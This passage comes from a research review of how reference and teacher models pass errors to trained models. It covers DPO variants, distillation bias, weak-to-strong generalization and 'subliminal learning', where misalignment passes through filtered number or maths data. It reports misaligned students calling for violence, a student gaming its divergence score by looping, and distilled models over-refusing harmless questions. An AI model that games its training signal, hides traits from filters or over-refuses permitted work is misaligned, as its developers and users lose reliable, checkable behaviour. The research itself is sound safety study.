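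Clipping also removes a safeguard against wrong labels. When the reference rightly disagrees with a label, DPO's updates weaken early, while HyPO keeps pushing the policy towards the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify label noise for this reason. Clipping reduces the influence of errors in the reference but increases that of errors in the labels, much as lowering β increases the influence of errors in the reward.

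### When DPO and reward-based training diverge

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and reward-based training are equivalent only if the reference never outweighs the reward gap, that is, if for every pair

m_ref > −Δ/β

where Δ is the true reward gap in favour of the preferred reply. If a pair fails the condition, the KL-penalised optimum has a negative margin, whereas DPO keeps trying to raise the margin. A DPO policy can then get stuck between m_ref and zero, better than the reference but still preferring the rejected reply.

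Chen and colleagues, however, prove that if the data contain the true proportions of people's choices, DPO and reward-based training share one optimum, whatever the sign of the margin. Yang and colleagues agree that the algebra behind DPO holds for either sign. Their proof that the two objectives differ uses pairs in which the same reply always wins. On such pairs a larger margin always lowers the DPO loss, so DPO has no finite optimum, whether or not the pairs meet the condition. The inequality therefore identifies the pairs on which the reference outweighs people's preference, but it doesn't determine when the two methods differ.

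Estimates of how many pairs fail it vary widely. With β at 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs failed for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because Δ/β averaged only 0.20 while the reference margins varied by tens of nats. But that average implies a reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that people choose the better reply 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale. If people preferred the better reply 70% of the time on every pair, Δ/β would be 8.5 and about 39% of pairs would fail, assuming the margins are roughly normally distributed. Chen and colleagues used the votes of several raters to calculate that perfect training would order 90% to 100% of pairs correctly for Zephyr-7B-DPO, depending on β. That is probably too optimistic, since their formula treats a unanimous vote as an infinitely strong preference.

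Yang and colleagues also made references worse on purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected replies from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO on the remaining pairs. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own method, constrained preference optimization, which adds a margin that depends on the reference's probabilities, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% from the same starting points. The loss affects how well a model recovers from a bad reference, but the worsened model was both the reference and the starting point, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by each role.

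In another test, the same method reached 34.0%, compared with 23.9% for DPO with the reference margin clipped at zero. Clipping may therefore be too weak a correction, but this comparison doesn't show that it is worse than leaving DPO unchanged.

### A reference that did not write the replies

A reference may also be a poor match for the preference data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents VRPO, a method that reduces noise in training by sampling extra replies from the reference and scoring them with a separate preference model. The correction from these extra replies is sure to average to zero only if the reference is the model that wrote the replies in the dataset.

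On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the reference on the same data, and a GPT judge preferred VRPO's replies to DPO's about 80% of the time. The gains were smaller on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, where DPO also improved little on its starting model. For TL;DR, the reference was a public model that other researchers had trained on a filtered version of the data, and it differed from the model that produced the preference pairs. Ye and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to this mismatch. This is plausible, but the two datasets also involve different tasks, and the team did not repeat the TL;DR run with a matching reference.

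They did vary the reference in a simulation with film reviews, where the best possible reward was 1. VRPO earned about 0.95 when both the reference and the preference model were right, between 0.8 and 0.95 when one was wrong, and less than 0.8 when both were wrong. This result is for VRPO, which samples from the reference during training. DPO only needs the reference's probabilities for replies already in the data, but these may be unreliable too. In their survey of preference methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) warn that DPO's implied reward is poorly calibrated wherever the reference gives a reply very little probability, which may happen when the reply is in another model's style.

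### Dropping the reference or improving it

*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference from the loss. It compares the two replies by their average log-probability per token and requires the preferred reply's average to be higher by a fixed margin. The reference's errors no longer set the target for each pair, although training still starts from a model that may share them. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval from all four starting models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points after adjusting for length. It also beat plain clipping on the Llama-3-8B base model, 30.7% to 28.8%. Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most users.

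Removing the reference probably doesn't fully explain SimPO's success. Contrastive preference optimization also uses no reference, yet it scored 13.1% on the Mistral-7B base model, compared with 22.6% for DPO and 27.3% for SimPO. Ye and colleagues found that contrastive preference optimization and ORPO, which is also reference-free, did worse than DPO on the Anthropic conversations. SimPO's length averaging and fixed margin may matter as much as the missing reference.

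The case for keeping a reference is strongest when the model trains on its own replies. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that SimPO's core corresponds to maximising reward plus entropy, the same kind of objective that produced gibberish in the first version of preference matching. They tried a length-adjusted form of that objective online, on TL;DR, with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. All three models quickly began to exploit the reward model at a learning rate where KL-penalised training stayed stable. Lower rates prevented this in the smallest and largest models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model never improved on its starting point. They ran each setting only once, so the middle model's result may be due to chance. They suggest that SimPO avoids these problems offline because the fixed dataset and the margin partly substitute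 for the reference.

DPO's reference restrains the policy less than a KL penalty does. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces closeness to the reference only at the optimum, not throughout training. Other researchers keep the reference but try to limit its harm, some by updating it during training. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) penalises the reply the reference produces when it always picks the most probable next token, but only while the policy still prefers the rejected reply.

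For a fixed set of reliable preference pairs, the evidence favours SimPO or a clipped reference over plain DPO. Yuan and colleagues got their best scores by combining a clipped loss with a reference already aligned by SimPO. For online training, the evidence favours keeping the KL penalty. Most of this evidence consists of win rates from a GPT judge, which are weak evidence of whether a particular fault has passed from the reference to the policy. The closest test in these experiments is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. HyPO and SimPO each beat DPO on it with three of the four starting models, but with the Mistral-7B base model DPO scored 40.3%, HyPO 39.1% and SimPO 33.1%.

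## How a student model takes over its teacher's errors

A student trained only to copy its teacher gets no reward or preference signal that could offset the teacher's errors, so a perfect copy would have all of them. Real students copy imperfectly, so they lose some of the teacher's errors, exaggerate others and add new ones.

### Three ways to copy a teacher

*How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) describes the standard method, in which developers sample one teacher reply per prompt and train the student to make that reply more probable. Averaged over many samples, this amounts to minimising KL(teacher ‖ student), which is lowest when the student is an exact copy of the teacher.

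Sampling the teacher's replies adds noise to the student's training data. If the teacher invents a source in 1% of its replies, about 100 of 10,000 sampled replies will contain one, give or take 10, which is a standard uncertainty of 0.1 percentage points in the rate. A million replies reduce the uncertainty to 0.01 points, but this only gives the student a more precise estimate of the teacher's error rate. Training on one reply per prompt can also make the student overconfident. If it memorises the replies, it will always invent a source on about 1% of the prompts and never on the rest.

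Sampled replies have the advantage that someone can check them before training. If a check catches nine in ten of the replies with invented sources, discarding the ones it catches lowers the rate in the data to about 0.1%, the target. Checking works only for faults that show in the text, and some traits pass to a student through data that show no sign of them.

Training the student on the teacher's full probabilities removes much of the sampling noise but makes filtering less effective. Even in an honest reply, the teacher gives some probability to an invented source when a citation begins, and the student learns that probability too.

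In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's own replies. The reward for each reply y is in effect log p_T(y) − log p_S(y), where p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. Suppose the student starts out inventing sources in 0.1% of its replies, the acceptable rate, while the teacher does so in 1%. A reply with an invented source then gets a reward of 2.3 nats, and an honest reply gets −0.009. Training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's higher error rate. The push is weak because only one reply in a thousand gets the positive reward, so a short run may leave the rate almost unchanged. For the same reason, a student can easily fail to learn good behaviour that the teacher shows only rarely.

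### Noise averages out and bias does not

Cui and Pei calculate how a teacher's errors reach the student in linear regression, where everything has an exact formula. The teacher answers each input x with x·θ_T plus random noise of variance σ_T². The true answers are x·θ* plus noise of variance σ_η². The student never sees the true answers and fits a line to the teacher's. Its expected squared error on n test inputs is

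(1/n) ‖X_test(θ_T − θ*)‖² + σ_T² · (1/n) tr(X_test(XᵀX)⁻¹X_testᵀ) + σ_η²

where the rows of X and X_test are the training and test inputs, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To derive it, write the student's fitted weights as the teacher's weights plus a term that depends only on the teacher's noise. Subtracting the true answers leaves three parts: the difference between teacher and truth, the noise that reached the student, and the noise in the true answers. When these are squared and averaged, the cross terms vanish because the two noises are independent and average zero.

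The first term is the teacher's squared bias, which the student takes over in full. The second term is the teacher's noise, which the student reduces by fitting one line to many answers. If the test inputs resemble the training inputs, this second term is roughly σ_T² times the number of features divided by the number of training examples. The third term would remain even for a perfect student.

Averaging k teacher answers for each input divides the second term by k. The table shows an example with 10 features, 1,000 training inputs, teacher noise of variance 4, a squared bias of 0.25 and ground-truth noise of variance 1.

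| Teacher answers averaged per input | Squared bias | Propagated teacher noise | Ground-truth noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.008 | 1 | 1.258 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 1 | 1.2504 |

The variance between separately trained students also falls as 1/k. With a hundred answers per input, the students would agree closely with one another, but they would all share the teacher's bias.

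Cui and Pei also propose weighting the teacher's and the student's estimates by the inverse of their variances. This gives the least noisy combination, but variance does not measure bias. A teacher that gave the same wrong answer every time would have zero variance and receive all the weight.

The noise results were tested on the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 records of house prices, by training 1,000 students at each noise level. The variance of the teacher's noise ranged from zero to twice the variance of the prices. The variance between students grew in proportion to the noise for linear regression, and faster than that for small neural networks. Averaging just two teacher answers per input brought a large improvement in both cases.

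In another experiment, students learned only the teacher's most probable label for each example. On Covertype, which involves predicting forest types from map data, a neural-network teacher was right 80.96% of the time and its student 79.29%. The student's mean entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was about half the teacher's, at 0.221 compared with 0.459. This difference is much larger than the standard uncertainty of each mean, which is about 0.003. Cui and Pei find no significant difference because the ranges of one standard deviation around the two means overlap, but those standard deviations describe the spread across 10,000 test examples and are a hundred times larger than the uncertainty of the means.

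The paper's language-model experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 on biomedical questions and distilled it into ten DistilGPT2 students. Scores measured how close each answer was in meaning to the expert answer, with 1 as the maximum. Students trained on one teacher answer per question averaged 0.319. Training on five answers raised this to 0.353, and the paper's averaging method raised it to 0.365. However, the variance between students did not fall; it was 0.015 with one answer and 0.017 with five. The 1/k rule covers only variation from sampling the teacher, and in these experiments the students differed mainly because of small changes in their initial weights. The teacher's sampling temperature made little difference.

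What Cui and Pei call systematic noise fell from 0.173 to 0.136. This measures how much more a student's answers vary than those of the same model trained directly on the expert answers, so it is not a measure of bias. The comparison also omits how similar the teacher's answers are to the expert answers, so it cannot show how much of the students' remaining error came from the teacher.

### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

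Averaging the teacher's answers doesn't remove the bias, because every answer contains it. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) keeps the biased teacher but changes what it predicts. The student makes predictions on examples with known answers. The teacher then learns to predict the student's errors, or residuals, and the student adjusts its predictions to remove them. This process repeats until the teacher predicts no remaining errors.

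Suppose a teacher always predicts half the correct value, so a student that matches it does too. In the residual method, the teacher instead predicts the student's remaining error. A student that starts at zero has an error equal to the full value. The teacher predicts half of that, so the student moves to one half. The remaining error is then one half, the teacher predicts a quarter, and the student moves to three quarters, then seven eighths, and so on. The teacher's bias stays the same, but it applies to a smaller error each time. If the teacher cannot detect some kind of error at all, it predicts zero for that error and the student never corrects it.

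Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that the two approaches can differ sharply, using regression problems in which the teacher shrinks its predictions towards zero by an amount that depends on a fixed parameter. The error of a student that matches this teacher stays above some constant, however large the sample and however well the developers tune the student. The residual method's error falls at the best rate any method could achieve with the same data. In one standard case, its squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2/3), where n is the number of labelled examples, so a thousand times more data makes it a hundred times smaller.

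The advantage was less clear on ImageNette, a set of 13,394 photographs in ten classes. The two researchers used deliberately small networks as teachers and tested the students on images with five levels of corruption. Plain matching did slightly better when the corruption was light, but the residual method overtook it as the corruption grew. On blurred images, the residual method's advantage was much larger with the more biased teacher.

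The method needs ground-truth labels, and developers have to refit the teacher to the student's errors in every round. To use it against invented sources, someone would have to check the sources in a sample of the student's replies, and the teacher would then learn to predict where else the student goes wrong. This could plausibly work for faults that people or programs can check, such as false citations and arithmetic mistakes. It is much less suitable for judgements such as whether a refusal was reasonable, because developers often rely on a teacher for these when trustworthy labels are scarce. Refitting a large language model in every round would also be expensive. The theory and tests cover only regression and classification, not written replies.

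### How a student can outperform its teacher

A student can sometimes beat its teacher without seeing any true labels. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong pretrained model learns from a weaker model's labels and ends up more accurate than the weaker model. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove that under certain conditions

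KL(truth ‖ student) ≤ KL(truth ‖ teacher) − KL(student ‖ teacher)

The last term is the misfit, the student's disagreement with the teacher that remains after training. The student's gain over the teacher is at least as large as the misfit.

The proof extends Pythagoras's theorem. For squared error, everything the student can represent can be drawn as a straight line, with the truth on the line and the teacher off it. The closest the student can get to the teacher is the foot of the perpendicular from the teacher to the line. If the teacher is 5 units from the truth and 4 from the line, the student ends up 3 units from the truth, because 5² = 4² + 3². The student loses the part of the teacher's error perpendicular to the line, which it cannot represent, and keeps all of the part along the line.

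A language model can easily represent a habit of inventing a source once in a hundred replies, so this mechanism would not remove it. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that when the student can represent the teacher exactly, training reproduces the teacher and the misfit is zero.

The guarantee requires three conditions. The student must be able to represent the truth (realisability). The functions available to it must form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also available. Training must minimise KL(student ‖ teacher), whereas standard training on a teacher's labels minimises KL(teacher ‖ student). Ordinary classifiers do not form a convex set, so the experiments used mixtures of 100 final layers trained on top of a frozen model. The guarantee for a mixture of k layers includes an extra error term that shrinks as 1/√k.

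With GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger GPT-2 models as students, every student had a lower test loss than the teacher on all four text datasets. Larger students had more misfit and a lower loss, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which contradicts the inequality. Much of the discrepancy came from a failure of realisability, since even students trained on the true labels kept a noticeable loss. Developers can measure misfit without true labels, but using it to estimate improvement would have overstated the gain in these experiments.

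Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, remove the convexity and realisability conditions. Their result holds on average over the random choices that produce a teacher and a student, and adds a remainder:

error(student) ≤ error(teacher) − misfit + ε

The remainder ε is proportional to the student's own error and to the student's distance from the average of all the teachers that could have produced it. If the student matches that average, ε is zero and the gain equals the spread of individual teachers around the average. As in linear regression, the student drops errors that vary between teachers, but an error they all share stays in the average and therefore in the student.

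Developers usually have one frozen teacher, so an average over the teachers they might have trained does not guarantee an improvement with that teacher. Xu and colleagues approximated the average with an ensemble of teachers, each fine-tuned on a different part of the data. On Amazon reviews, the ensemble's students had a lower test loss than students of single teachers, mainly because their variance was lower, but bias accounted for much more of the loss than variance did.

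They also recommend reverse cross-entropy, −Σ p_S(y) · log p_T(y), as a training loss when the teacher is unsure. The standard loss is −Σ p_T(y) · log p_S(y). On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, a 14-billion-parameter student with a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher reached 67.45% accuracy with the reverse loss and 66.03% with the standard one. Using the reverse loss only where the teacher was least confident gave 69.20%. But on a dataset about harmlessness, the same pair did worse with the reverse loss alone (94.93%) than with the standard one (96.03%).

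Reverse cross-entropy also changes which errors pass to the student. Used alone, it is lowest when the student always gives the teacher's most probable answer. A wrong answer that the teacher gives 1% of the time would disappear, but one that it gives 60% of the time would become the student's answer every time.

### How a student can become more biased than its teacher

Amplification can also happen when the teacher has been trained to reduce its bias. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied classifiers that rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it. They trained teachers with eight methods for reducing this reliance, then distilled those teachers into smaller students. They measured each model's reliance on the shortcut by how much lower it scored on data where the shortcut fails than on familiar data.

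Students were generally more biased than their teachers. On average, teacher and student differed by 5.1 points on familiar data, 7.3 points on the harder data and 12.7 points in the gap between those two scores. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Losses of 5.1 and 7.3 points would widen the gap by only 2.2 points, and even changes in opposite directions could account for at most 12.4. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size. A bigger teacher did not reliably help. In one case, moving to a larger teacher widened the smallest student's gap from 6.5 to 8.1 points.

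Distillation itself may not be the main cause. Cheng and colleagues also trained models of the student's size without a teacher, using the same debiasing methods. On average, these differed from the distilled students by only 2.2 points in the gap between familiar and harder data, and by 0.7 points on the harder data, so most of the difference between teacher and student probably comes from the student's smaller size. The distilled students had a wider gap because they scored better on familiar data and about the same on the harder data.

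Better training data was the most effective remedy, reducing the difference between the teacher's gap and the student's from 12.7 to 8.2 points. Distilling in several steps, through models of intermediate size, reduced it to 9.9, because each student was closer in size to its teacher and copied it more faithfully. The experiments used text and image classifiers such as BERT and ResNet, so the effect may differ in chat models.

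### Separating imported error from transfer error

For a single behaviour, such as the share of replies with an invented source, the student's error splits into two parts:

student − target = (teacher − target) + (student − teacher)

If the student copies the teacher's error in full, the first bracket is the imported error and the second is the transfer error. If it doesn't, the second bracket mixes errors the student failed to copy with errors that training added. Either way, the calculation needs the teacher's error rate on the same prompts, so auditors have to know which model was the teacher.

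Comparisons of distilled models often lack that measurement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from stronger reasoning models with similar models given ordinary instruction tuning. On prompts that tried to provoke bias without naming a particular group, the distilled models gave stereotyped replies 8.75% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 1.82%. On neutral prompts, the rates were 10.50% and 4.91%.

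The increase from 1.82% to 8.75% shows that the two kinds of model behave differently, but not whether the stereotypes came from the teacher. If the target is zero, several explanations fit the same result:

| Teacher's rate, if it were | Imported error | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 point | 7.75 points |
| 8.75% | 8.75 points | 0 |
| 12% | 12 points | −3.25 points |

In the first case, developers should change how they distil the model. In the second, they need a better teacher. In the third, the student is already less biased than its teacher, so copying the teacher more faithfully would make it worse. A difference from the baseline may also come from the student model as it was before distillation.

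Other behaviours moved in different directions. Toxicity on neutral prompts was higher for the distilled models (20.28%) than for the baselines (17.72%). When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal data, the distilled models leaked such data less often, in 5.12% of cases compared with 22.36% for the baselines. On harmless ethical questions, the distilled models refused to answer 32% of the time, compared with 0.52% for the baselines. An overall score would hide these differences, so each behaviour needs its own split between imported and transfer error.

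Kini and colleagues also measured how far models with 1.5 billion parameters had moved from their baseline, and suggest KL divergence as a warning sign. Their toxicity results show the limits of this measure, because almost the same divergence accompanied very different changes in behaviour. On neutral prompts, the divergence was 357 nats for the distilled model and 346 for a model trained with reinforcement learning. Yet average toxicity across models of each type rose by 2.6 percentage points for distillation and by 13.7 for reinforcement learning.

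### Low divergence from repetitive text

A small divergence from the teacher can also be misleading, especially in on-policy distillation, where the teacher's probabilities depend on text the student has written. Once a sentence has appeared several times in a row, language models usually assign a high probability to another repetition. In what is called student-induced teacher hacking, a student can therefore reduce its divergence by falling into a loop, where the teacher's predictions almost perfectly match its own.

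Suppose that a small student cannot match its teacher exactly, and diverges from it by 0.3 nats per token on ordinary text. A normal reply of 200 tokens then has a total divergence of 60 nats. Now suppose the student writes 20 ordinary tokens and then repeats itself for 980 more. The teacher gives the first 20 repeated tokens low probability, so they add 1 nat each, but the next 960 add only 0.01 nats each. The total for this reply is 6 + 20 + 9.6, or about 36 nats, which averages 0.036 nats per token. The repetitive reply is useless, yet its divergence is lower than the normal reply's, both in total and per token.

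A student may learn to repeat itself in loops that the teacher hardly ever writes. This is transfer error, even though the teacher's scores rewarded the loops. A student able to copy the teacher exactly could reach zero divergence with normal text and would gain nothing from repetition. For a weaker student, a falling divergence may mean that it has learned to imitate the teacher or that it has found text on which their predictions easily match. Measuring the divergence on replies written by the teacher would help tell these apart, because a student that always loops gives normal replies a very low probability. Counting repeated phrases and checking whether the replies answer the question would detect the looping more directly.

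## Traits that pass through data showing no sign of them

Developers who train a student model on a teacher model's replies can filter out the bad replies first, but this removes only faults that show in the text. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found that a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. They call this subliminal learning.

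### A preference for owls, carried by numbers

In the main experiment, the teacher and the student were both copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told the teacher in a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then asked it to continue sequences of numbers and collected 30,000 replies. A filter discarded every reply that was not a plain list of numbers, between 23% and 38% of the total depending on the teacher. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the prompt about owls.

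Cloud and colleagues then asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It named owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. They tried five animals and five trees, and in every case the student shifted towards its teacher's choice. Numbers from a teacher with no special prompt, or from teachers that favoured other animals, had no comparable effect. Those from teachers that favoured other animals often made the student name the target animal less often. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the transfer, so their order matters.

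Harmful behaviour passed to students in the same way. To make a misaligned teacher, the team fine-tuned the larger GPT-4.1 on code with security flaws, which is known to make models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This teacher also wrote number sequences, and the filter now removed any reply containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The team then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. When asked neutral questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, this student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, some of which called for violence. The original model gave none, and students of two control teachers, which had trained on harmless versions of the code data, stayed below 1%. The 10% may overstate the rate in ordinary use, because the questions also asked for a list of single words, and the researchers found that this resemblance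 to the training prompts increased the effect.

Worked solutions to school maths problems, which are closer to what developers use, gave a similar result. The filter kept only solutions that had the right answer and that a judge model rated harmless. It discarded 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, but the student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

Several checks make it unlikely that the filters missed faint references to owls or violence. A language model asked to identify the trait from the data did no better than chance. Putting the training examples in the student's prompt, instead of training on them, did not shift its preferences. Other models did not pick up the trait from the same data.

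### Why the starting model matters

Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano changed the preferences of GPT-4.1 nano, but not reliably those of GPT-4.1 or of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden references to owls, since any capable model should have been able to learn from those. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the only two different models that passed traits to each other, and according to an OpenAI developer, they began from the same weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model.

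Cloud and colleagues prove that some transfer is almost unavoidable if the two models start with identical weights and each takes one small training step. For a student trained with squared error, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training gives the teacher its trait by changing its weights by a small amount d, in the direction that reduces its training loss fastest.
2. The same weights also affect unrelated outputs. On a prompt x, the outputs change by about J(x)d, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.
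3. The student starts from the weights the teacher had before this change, so J(x)d is the whole difference between their outputs. To reduce it, gradient descent moves the student's weights in the direction J(x)ᵀJ(x)d, averaged over the training prompts.
4. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own is the average of |J(x)d|². A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher.

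The student also improves on the loss that gave the teacher its trait, unless the overlap is exactly zero. The argument doesn't depend on what the prompts are about.

A model with only two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Both start at zero. The model's preference for owls equals a, and some feature of the numbers it writes equals a + b. Training the teacher to favour owls raises a to 0.1, which also shifts its numbers by 0.1. A student trained to match those numbers raises both weights equally, because both affect the numbers equally, and stops when each is 0.05. Its numbers now match the teacher's, and it has half the teacher's preference for owls. Raising b alone would have matched the numbers without creating the preference, but gradient descent raises both weights. The sensitivity coefficient for this trait is 0.5. Nobody could work that out from the numbers, because it depends on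 what the weights do inside the model.

If the teacher and student start from different weights, most of the difference between their outputs existed before the teacher acquired the trait. Imitating the teacher then mainly teaches the student those older differences, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The proof does not cover real training, which takes many steps on sampled and filtered text. A test with small image classifiers came closer. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had 50 spare outputs that played no part in its training. The student learned to copy only the spare outputs, on images of random noise, and still became good at recognising digits. Students whose starting weights differed from the teacher's failed, though they partly succeeded if they had first learned to imitate the untrained teacher. Models that have been trained to imitate one another might therefore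 pass on traits even without a common origin.

In language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the trait to a single direction in the teacher's activations, the internal values it computes while reading a prompt. Removing this direction while the teacher wrote its data eliminated nearly all transfer, and adding it to a model with no special prompt was enough to cause transfer. The signal seems to be in a few places in the text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues on the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly stopped the transfer, but finding them requires the teachers' predictions as well as the text.

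### Separating the teacher from the data

When a student trains on its teacher's text, the teacher's influence is hard to tell apart from the data's. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three domains (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation), with harmless and harmful replies for each of the twelve combinations. They then created a misaligned teacher by fine-tuning a model on the harmful replies from one combination. The student started as the same model before fine-tuning and learned from the teacher on 240 harmless prompts covering 29 subjects.

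The experiment compared the three forms of distillation described in the previous section. For the two that use the teacher's text, a judge model first removed any reply that scored below 60 out of 100 for alignment or coherence. The table gives the share of test replies that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over the twelve teachers and twelve kinds of test prompt.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3-14B |
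|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.1% | 46.5% | 49.8% |
| Student trained on the teacher's replies | 29.8% | 26.3% | 27.1% |
| Student that matches the teacher's full probabilities on those replies | 39.9% | 36.0% | 39.7% |
| Student that writes its own replies, which the teacher scores | 41.2% | 36.5% | 38.9% |

In the last row, the teacher wrote none of the training text. Askin and colleagues tested whether training had simply reinforced the few harmful replies that the student happened to produce. They removed the misaligned replies before each update, which left 80–85% of all replies. After three passes through the prompts, the student was as misaligned as one trained without the filter.

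The evidence from the first two kinds of student is less clear-cut than the evidence from numbers. A medical reply that scores 65 for alignment may still play down a risk, and a student could learn that slant directly from the text. Maths problems leave less room for this. In one comparison, Llama teachers gave misaligned replies 83.3% of the time and the original model 6.7%. Their students gave misaligned replies 57.6–71.5% of the time after training on the broad prompts, but only 24.5–31.8% after training on maths problems, even though the maths set had six times as many examples. The students thus acquired 66–85% of the teacher's excess over the original model from the broad prompts and 23–33% from maths. In a further test, students trained on the maths dataset's own reference answers, and the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The students still gave misaligned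 replies 21.8% of the time, an increase over the original model equal to about a fifth of the teacher's excess.

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where misalignment appears and the data determine how much of it passes. In one test, they used two Qwen3-14B teachers, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on summaries about sport. Each supervised students on replies written by either model. On medical tutoring prompts, students of the first teacher gave misaligned replies 65.2% or 61.5% of the time, depending on which model wrote the training replies, and students of the second did so 5.0% or 8.5% of the time. The teacher clearly mattered more than which model wrote the text, but it also largely determined the amount of misalignment, since the students' averages over four kinds of prompt were about 52% for the first teacher and 15% for the second. Changing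 the data alters the fraction of a teacher's error that passes, but the total also depends on how large that error was.

Distillation can also pass on good behaviour. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to train students that were already misaligned, without filtering any data. All three forms of distillation brought misalignment back close to the original model's level. This could work even when the training text was the harmful text that had caused the misalignment. Aligned teachers transferred their behaviour more completely than misaligned teachers, which never passed on their full rate of misalignment. The researchers suggest this is because the models had already received extensive safety training. If so, a model with less safety training might not recover so easily.

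### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, and their width, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on number sequences at many ranks. The table shows how often students named the teacher's favourite animal.

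| LoRA rank | Cat | Wolf | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.5% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 50.4% | 21.1% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 37.1% | 71.9% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 10.3% | 6.5% |

Transfer was strongest at a middle rank, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when the team trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the prompt: the student that named wolves 50.4% of the time did so only 12.9% of the time without the system prompt from its training. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student can either memorise the patterns in the numbers or reproduce them by adopting the teacher's preference. In the two-weight example, memorising would correspond to raising b alone, and adopting the preference to raising both weights.

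Later work weakens the argument about rank. The paper's training details list only one learning rate, with no separate one for training all the weights. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports a follow-up by Feng in which the peak at middle ranks disappeared with enough data and a learning rate tuned for each rank. In its own experiments, traits passed more strongly at ranks 128 and 256 when LoRA changed only the early layers, so the choice of layers also matters.

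The evidence is mixed on whether traits transfer when training updates all the weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found no transfer in a small model with AdamW, the usual optimiser, at any of eight learning rates. With plain stochastic gradient descent, traits passed, but more weakly than with LoRA. The paper also cites two other teams that found transfer after training all the weights, one of them with a variant of AdamW.

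| Study | Weights trained in the student | Did traits pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and colleagues, GPT models | Not disclosed by OpenAI | Yes |
| Cloud and colleagues, Qwen | LoRA, rank 8 | For a few animals |
| Cloud and colleagues, digit classifier | All | Yes |
| Askin and colleagues | LoRA, rank 32 | Yes |
| Nief and colleagues | LoRA, ranks 1 to 512 | Mostly at middle ranks |
| Nief and colleagues | All | No |
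| *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* | All | Only with plain gradient descent |

The digit classifier and the results with gradient descent show that LoRA is not necessary for the effect. But LoRA makes the effect much easier to produce in language models. Askin and colleagues used LoRA throughout, so their results do not count against the criticism. Nief and colleagues tested only preferences, such as favourite animals. None of the studies in the table is known to have tested whether misalignment passes to a language model when training changes all its weights. This is the largest gap in the evidence, since developers of large models may well train them that way. Companies that offer fine-tuning to customers often use LoRA, so the effect would matter to them even if it were purely an artefact of LoRA.

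### Traits that turn into related traits

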